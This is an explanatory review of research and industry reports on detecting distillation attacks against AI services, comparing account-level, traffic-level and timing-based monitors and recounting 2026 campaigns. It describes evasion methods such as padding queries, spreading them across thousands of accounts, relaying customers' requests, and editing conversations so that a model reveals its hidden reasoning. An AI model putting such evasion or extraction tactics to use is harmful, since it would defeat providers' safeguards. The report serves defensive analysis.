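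| Accounts | Colluders | Two-scale | Hollowed | Multi-outlier | Multi-outlier, padded campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2,500 | 2% | 42% | 0% | 100% | 83% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 15% | 0% | 93% | 77% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0% | 3% | 100% | 17% |

When Khilar applied the two-scale score to the true list of colluders, they scored above the threshold at every population size. In the larger populations, the search failed to find them because groups of honest users stood out more. Multi-outlier selection mostly solves this problem by examining several groups, but without hindsight its lowest false-alarm rate was 5% in populations of 5,000 to 7,552. There it caught 53% to 100% of undisguised campaigns and 3% to 10% of padded ones. Khilar concludes that no detector was both well calibrated and effective when colluders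 made up 2.5% of accounts or fewer.

Hollowed selection, the best method against padding, is therefore useless in the larger populations. The method that works there misses padding when it runs at a tolerable false-alarm rate. Dividing the population into small groups doesn't help. When each group contained a single colluder, every detector failed in all 352 tests.

### The two designs on the same traffic

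Khilar also ran the MMD monitor on the development weeks. Its threshold was meant to give a 1% false-alarm rate, but the actual rate was 11.6%, and it detected 60% of undisguised mathematics campaigns. The two-scale test detected 93%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.7%. In a separate run, with both thresholds set in hindsight to give 1% false alarms, the MMD monitor detected 58% and the two-scale test detected 80%.

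Most of the gap between 11.6% here and the 0.3% that Liu and colleagues measured probably comes from changes in traffic over time. Their test windows came from the same pool as the benign history, while in a real log next month's users ask about different things. Khilar also used a different encoder and different batch sizes, and was testing a rival's method, so a more sympathetic test might give different numbers. Still, any monitor that compares traffic with a fixed record of normal use risks having a threshold that works one month and fails the next. The two-scale score is less affected because it is a ratio calculated within one group, so most changes that affect everyone cancel out.

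The MMD monitor needs no account records, works on both single-account and mixed traffic, and handles many published attacks, whereas Khilar's main results concern one mathematics dataset. However, Khilar's monitor identifies accounts, while the MMD monitor flags only a suspicious window of traffic, so someone still has to find out which accounts are responsible.

The researchers in both studies assembled the campaigns themselves, and neither study includes a relay. Khilar built the colluding accounts from queries drawn across a pool, so the accounts lack a real person's habits. Hollowed selection usually ranked even accounts filled with random real prompts above ordinary ones, which suggests that some of its success comes from how the accounts were built.

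Neither study uses traffic from a commercial API, where software sends most of the queries. A company whose program inserts each customer complaint into the same prompt sends thousands of near-identical requests, possibly from several accounts. Coordination among honest users is probably stronger in API traffic than in WildChat. Even in WildChat, one measure of it rose from 1.14 times the level expected by chance in the development weeks to 2.22 times in the later weeks.

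Khilar is the paper's only author, the false-alarm rates come from 17 weeks of one public log, and nobody else has repeated the tests. However, Khilar wrote down 184 predictions before the experiments and published the outcomes, including the 74 that failed, which is more open than most papers on query monitors.

### Using timing to find the rest of a campaign

A monitor that finds a few colluders can still be useful if another method can use them to find the others. In the pooled populations, a provider that already knew 30% of the colluders could find 96% to 100% of all colluders by looking for accounts with similar deviations, although this again relied on hindsight and on knowing the true size of the campaign.

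Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, does the same with timing and ignores what the queries say. An attacker with 40 accounts might run eight programs, each of which sends a request, waits for the answer, and then sends the next request from another account. At most eight accounts are ever busy at once, and when one stops, another soon starts. Independent users do not take turns like this. The paper measures it with the ratio

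R = variance of the total number of requests in progress / sum of the variances for each account

R is about 1 for independent accounts. If the programs choose among M accounts at random and each program is busy a fraction p of the time, R is (1 − p)/(1 − p/M). With p = 0.8 and M = 40, R is 0.2/0.98, or about 0.2.

The method starts with a known fifth of a campaign's accounts and ranks all the others by how well their activity fits around the known ones. On a test server with 742 accounts, it ranked a colluding account above an unrelated one 92% to 98% of the time within 20 minutes when the attacker's software picked accounts at random, picked them by task, or sent each request from two accounts at once. The figure was about 80% when the software stayed on one account until the service refused it. At 95%, an average of 5% of unrelated accounts rank above each colluder, which is about 35 accounts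 on the test server and 5,000 on a service with 100,000. A large provider would therefore have to narrow the search in some other way first.

Khilar also ran the method on three hours of real traffic from a commercial AI service. It correctly classified 10 of 11 simulated campaigns added to that traffic. It also found two real groups, of 46 and 56 accounts, that appeared to be relays. The method failed to find added campaigns when it had no known accounts to start from.

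If each program always uses the same account, timing reveals nothing, because the traffic is statistically the same as honest customers' long jobs. A legitimate company that spreads its work over several accounts looks exactly like an attacker. The method ranked such a company's accounts correctly 100% of the time.

An active test in Khilar's earlier study had the same difficulty. The provider slows down a suspicious group of accounts in randomly chosen weeks and checks whether other accounts take over its work. In simulations, the test detected every campaign that moved its queries to other accounts, but it also flagged an honest team with backup accounts in 82% to 98% of runs.

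### The shortage of confirmed attacks

All these experiments rely on simulated attacks because outsiders have no confirmed real ones. Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, notes that no public dataset of chatbot sessions has labels for abuse. Providers have good reason not to publish one, Lee adds, since attackers could use it to learn what the detectors catch. Lee therefore simulated a service with several kinds of abuse, including distillation campaigns run from many accounts, and trained a classifier to recognise abusive sessions.

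The classifier scored 0.993 out of 1 when measured against the true labels, which are known in a simulation. The score combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) and detection rate. Against the labels a real security team would have, which arrive late and contain mistakes, the same classifier scored 0.313.

The first figure is weak evidence about real attackers, because the simulation generated the patterns that the classifier then learned. The second is more informative. But a provider that tests its monitor against the cases its staff have confirmed will count every unconfirmed attacker the monitor flags as a false alarm, and won't count attackers whom both the staff and the monitor missed. A provider therefore can't get reliable error rates from real traffic unless it also investigates a random sample of the accounts that nobody suspected.

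## What companies and governments report from services in use

Unlike outside researchers, providers have traffic from real attempts to copy a model. During 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publicly described such campaigns, and US agencies added their own account. Most of the underlying data remains private, and the companies have a stake in what they report because the parties they name are usually competitors.

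### The February accusations

In a memo sent to a committee of the US House of Representatives on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of using "new, obfuscated methods" to get past OpenAI's detection systems, TechInformed reports. Google described a campaign that sent more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model. According to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, Google blamed companies and researchers looking for a competitive edge. The number of requests does not show how Google noticed the campaign.

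On 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Signals that Anthropic names |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Identical patterns, coordinated timing and shared payment methods across accounts; request metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI, maker of the Kimi models | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
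| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

Anthropic found that the prompts differed from normal use in volume, structure and focus, and it lists repetitive structure and heavy traffic in a few areas among the hallmarks of a model-stealing attack. But to decide who was behind each campaign, it relied on information that PRADA and its successors don't use, including IP addresses, metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors.

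Attackers also hid their queries among other traffic, much as simulated attackers did in tests. Anthropic describes a reseller that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed its copying queries with unrelated customers' requests. In the tests of PRADA and VarDetect, cover queries added to the attacker's costs, but a reseller's other customers supply these queries and presumably pay for them.

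Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

### Alibaba's campaign and the relays

By September, Anthropic had reported much larger numbers. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes campaigns to seven Chinese companies "with high confidence". The largest campaign, which Anthropic attributes to operators affiliated with Alibaba, produced over 151 million exchanges between May and July, or about 1.6 million a day.

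Alibaba's software allegedly added the same prompt to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning before answering. A prompt repeated millions of times should be easy for a monitor to find, but Anthropic does not say that the prompt exposed the campaign.

The campaign used two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first pool, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second. Some accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an account did not always belong to a single attacker.

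Anthropic also reports that distillation produced significant gains in its own research with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. If so, its defences did not stop the largest campaigns before the attackers had a useful amount of data.

Anthropic alleges that over ten days Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. According to Anthropic, Moonshot returned Claude's answers to the customers, who thought they were using Kimi, and kept at least some of the exchanges as training material. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of doing the same with requests from people who used its models through certain coding tools.

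A relay forwards real customers' requests, so its queries may be impossible to distinguish from ordinary use. Anthropic does not explain how it discovered these two relays. It generally looks for metadata and irregular activity that point to resellers' accounts, then tries to link a whole group of accounts to one organisation before acting.

Xiaomi is accused of saving its users' conversations with its own models and later replaying them to Claude. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought stored conversations from third-party vendors. A company that buys conversations doesn't have to send the provider any queries, and if it sends none, the provider's logs contain only the customers who originally held the conversations.

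### OpenAI's July campaign

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an attempt to obtain its models' protected reasoning, the internal record that a model writes while working through a task. OpenAI withholds this record from customers. The attackers manipulated conversations so that the model reproduced the reasoning in readable form, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database.

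Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI first saw low-level activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it counted 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted a similar extraction pattern. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation, there were 15,000 suspicious users.

Those counts are based on the content of the requests. Someone who wants hidden reasoning has to ask for it in some form, which gives a detector more evidence than a medical question or a piece of broken code does. OpenAI's response went beyond examining the content of requests. It banned the accounts, tightened sign-up and infrastructure controls, expanded network monitoring and fixed the bug that had let reasoning from one conversation be read in another.

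### How much each account sent

Dividing the published totals by the number of accounts gives a rough estimate of the activity a per-account monitor would have recorded.

| Campaign, as alleged | Period | Requests | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on Claude | Up to February | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 |
| Alibaba on Claude | Peak day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
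| Xiaomi on Claude | 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 270 |
| Moonshot's relay to Claude | 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 56 |
| July campaign on OpenAI | 2 days | 16,000 | 4,000 | 4 |

PRADA starts testing an account only after it has collected more than 100 distances, and VarDetect only after its queue holds 100 queries. In the last two campaigns, an account with average traffic would have sent too few queries for either monitor to test it. Alibaba's accounts sent enough in a day for either monitor to test them, but the tests might not have caught them.

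The number of queries probably varied widely between accounts, and OpenAI's count covers only the prompts that matched its pattern. The low averages still support the researchers who look for groups of accounts. Khilar's simulated colluders each sent about 33 queries per week, close to the roughly 39 that an average account in Moonshot's relay would have sent.

Monitors that test all traffic together, like the one by Liu and colleagues, avoid this problem if attackers account for enough of that traffic. Nearly 3 million exchanges a day is an enormous attack, but nobody outside the company can calculate what share of Claude's traffic it represents without knowing the total.

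### The joint advisory

In April, the White House accused China of industrial-scale distillation in a memo that, as quoted by ASIS International, described "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), and said that these companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness".

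The agencies advise companies to look for unusual prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour. They highlight three signs: a mismatch between what an account pays for and how much it uses, new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, and traffic on the scale of a large business. All three are easy to check without reading any queries. An honest company that switches from another provider and moves its whole workload on the first day would also show these signs.

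Their second recommendation is to "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers, so that the answers are less useful as training data. Some academic defences do this too, and both risk altering the answers given to customers who are wrongly suspected. The advisory warns that the accused companies test the quality of the responses they receive to detect such countermeasures. A small business that relies on the answers is less likely to run such tests, so it might take longer than an attacker to notice the alterations.

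Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It states that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Later versions of V3 may explain part of the mismatch, but the claim as written cannot be right about R1, which had been available since January 2025. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download, so copying it would not require access to OpenAI's service.

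These errors don't refute the broader accusation, which partly matches reports from Anthropic and OpenAI. But the agencies may have relied on data from those same companies, so the match is weaker confirmation than it seems.

### The fall of 90% to 99%

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, reports "early evidence" that new methods have cut distillers' data collection by around 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes a more exact description, in which "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" is 10 to 100 times lower than before. The figure therefore measures how much of Claude's reasoning attackers obtained, not how many queries they sent or how many final answers they collected.

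*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, divides the defence into three layers and gives one figure for their combined effect.

| Layer | How it works | Does it have to detect an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted access to reasoning | Limits on who can reuse a record of Claude's reasoning, and in what context | No |
| Classifiers | A two-stage system blocks attempts to extract reasoning | Yes |
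| Cost of repeated attempts | Tighter usage limits for accounts that keep trying, and charges for blocked requests | Yes |

This list doesn't treat account checks as a separate layer, but Anthropic's September report describes requiring users to prove their identity when there are signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and banning those who fail. According to 许, Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts for distillation, some within two hours of the start of an attack. At the rate of Alibaba's peak day, an average account would send about 70 requests in that time. But Just Security notes that in the February campaigns, new accounts replaced the banned ones within hours.

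#### Restricting access without judging the customer

The first layer works even if no monitor raises an alarm. Claude's reasoning reaches developers as an encrypted block, which their software sends back with the next message so Claude can continue where it left off. According to Anthropic's developer help page *Preserved thinking*, attackers edited the conversation around these blocks to get Claude to print their contents. The service now checks that each block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If they differ, the request fails, unless the developer has chosen to have the block removed instead.

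Anthropic first applied the rule to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, because it saw the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. The rule covers every API account for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which were released in November. On several recent models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can have it read, which makes it harder for an attacker to continue from a new account after a ban.

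The rule applies to everyone, so it doesn't involve accusing anyone. But honest developers may have to rewrite their software if it edits earlier messages, for example to shorten a long conversation. The rule doesn't affect attackers who only want Claude's final answers.

How much protection a company gets from hiding its model's full reasoning depends on how useful that reasoning is for training a copy. 许 reports an Anthropic experiment in which a model trained on full reasoning records from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. A model trained on summaries scored 71.8%, which is 8.6 points lower. 许 does not give the student's score before training, so readers can't tell how much it learned from the summaries.

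#### Detection, and what the measurement can miss

According to 许, the classifiers have a false-positive rate below 0.1%, one of the few error rates that any provider has made public. They appear to judge attempts to extract reasoning, so the figure does not apply to a monitor that looks for copying through ordinary questions. If the rate is per request, a customer who sends 50,000 requests a month could have up to 50 wrongly blocked, and more if their work resembles an attack. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for blocked requests where the safeguard's false-positive rate is below 0.1%, so the customer would also pay for the wrongly blocked requests.

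A fall in harvested data is also hard for a provider to measure. Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises. If some attackers switched to a method it does not recognise, the count would fall and the defence would look more effective than it is.

Attackers can also switch to other models. Anthropic reports that safeguards on its Fable model degraded Zhipu's attacks, and that Zhipu then gave up on Fable and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model because it considered their protections weaker. According to 许, Anthropic warns that one company's defences may achieve little if others do not follow. Anthropic also says that blocking distillers, who are paying customers, has meant turning away a meaningful amount of revenue on trillions of tokens.

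#### OpenAI's internal test

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (20 November) describes a similar combination of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. O’Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026) reports that attacks in an internal test extracted protected reasoning from earlier prompts 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. A Chinese news article on the same report, 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), says six AI models acted as the attackers.

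This is a large improvement, and the number of attempts is known in the test, unlike in real traffic. But the developer chose the attackers, and the test measures how well the model and its safeguards keep reasoning hidden, not whether OpenAI can find a campaign among its customers.

O'Shei objects to hiding a model's reasoning from copiers because doing so also hides it from customers who run AI agents. These customers pay for the reasoning and use it to notice when an agent has stopped following instructions, sometimes before it does something destructive.

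### The accused companies

The accused companies' responses are largely missing. CyberScoop could not immediately reach the three laboratories that Anthropic accused in February. Johnson, who writes for CyberScoop, asked Moonshot about OpenAI's accusation, but the article includes no reply. Companies may have many reasons not to respond, so the lack of a reply is not evidence of guilt.

OpenAI said that people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the July activity, but that it was unclear whether all of the activity was related. Johnson notes that the post cites no technical evidence for the attribution. OpenAI declined to share more "for security reasons". Anthropic gives more detail, such as metadata that matched staff profiles, but outsiders cannot check the match because Anthropic does not publish the metadata.

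Anthropic and OpenAI describe similar methods in the same summer. Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of recovering protected reasoning by carrying it from one conversation into another, and OpenAI saw the same thing in July. The similarity makes it more likely that both companies saw a real campaign. It is weaker evidence of who ran it, since outside researchers found a similar weakness and reported it to OpenAI in August. Resellers also make it harder to identify who is responsible, because they send several clients' requests through the same accounts.

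In its February post, Anthropic argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for restricting chip exports to China, and 新智元 reports that OpenAI has called on Congress to act and to tighten export controls. These policy goals give both companies a reason to stress the scale of the problem, though they would have a reason to protect their models anyway.

### Honest customers caught by mistake

There is little public evidence about customers wrongly accused of model stealing. A complaint on the forum Hacker News in November 2026 is anonymous and unconfirmed, so it can't establish even one case. Providers' reports give a better idea of which customers are at risk.

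Blocking an API key can cut off people who have copied nothing, most clearly companies whose credentials were stolen. Anthropic reports that resellers often use stolen API keys that belong to legitimate businesses, which lose access if the provider blocks those keys. A reseller's ordinary customers may lose access too. They may be breaking the provider's rules by using the service from an unsupported country, but that is a different offence from distillation.

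Banning whole networks of accounts increases the risk of banning legitimate users. According to 新智元, OpenAI removes groups of connected accounts, from thousands to tens of thousands in a week. Banning connected accounts stops an attacker from simply moving to the next one, but it depends on linking the accounts correctly. Two strangers may share a network address or a payment service. Benchmark runs set off alarms in Khilar's experiments, and the teams that run them may share an employer and a set of test questions.

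Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts from July to December 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). These bans cover violations of every kind, and most of them probably had nothing to do with distillation. If even one ban in a thousand was a mistake, 1,450 account holders wrongly lost access in those six months. Anthropic sometimes asks customers it suspects for proof of identity, which gives honest ones a chance to keep their accounts but requires them to hand over personal documents.

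### Campaigns that nobody counted

Reports from several providers are strong evidence that large copying campaigns exist, whoever ran them. Their totals include only what the providers found, so they would leave out a campaign that sent ordinary questions through well-separated accounts, or a laboratory that bought its conversations from a vendor. The rise from 16 million exchanges in February to more than 151 million for Alibaba alone could reflect more copying, better detection or both.

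The number of bans doesn't measure how well a detector works. Ten thousand bans in a week could mean that a provider caught nearly every attacker, or that it caught a small fraction of them and banned many honest customers. Anthropic's February and September reports don't estimate how many campaigns it missed or give a rate of wrongful bans. They also describe several defences working at once, which makes it hard to measure what each one contributes. For example, if a classifier flags an account that a payment check would have caught the next day, the classifier has only sped up detection by a day.

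No provider is known to run PRADA or a direct successor. Anthropic mentions classifiers, "behavioral fingerprinting" and tools that find coordinated accounts, but names no published method. Some of these tools may compare embeddings much as the academic monitors do, but Anthropic has not released enough detail to tell.
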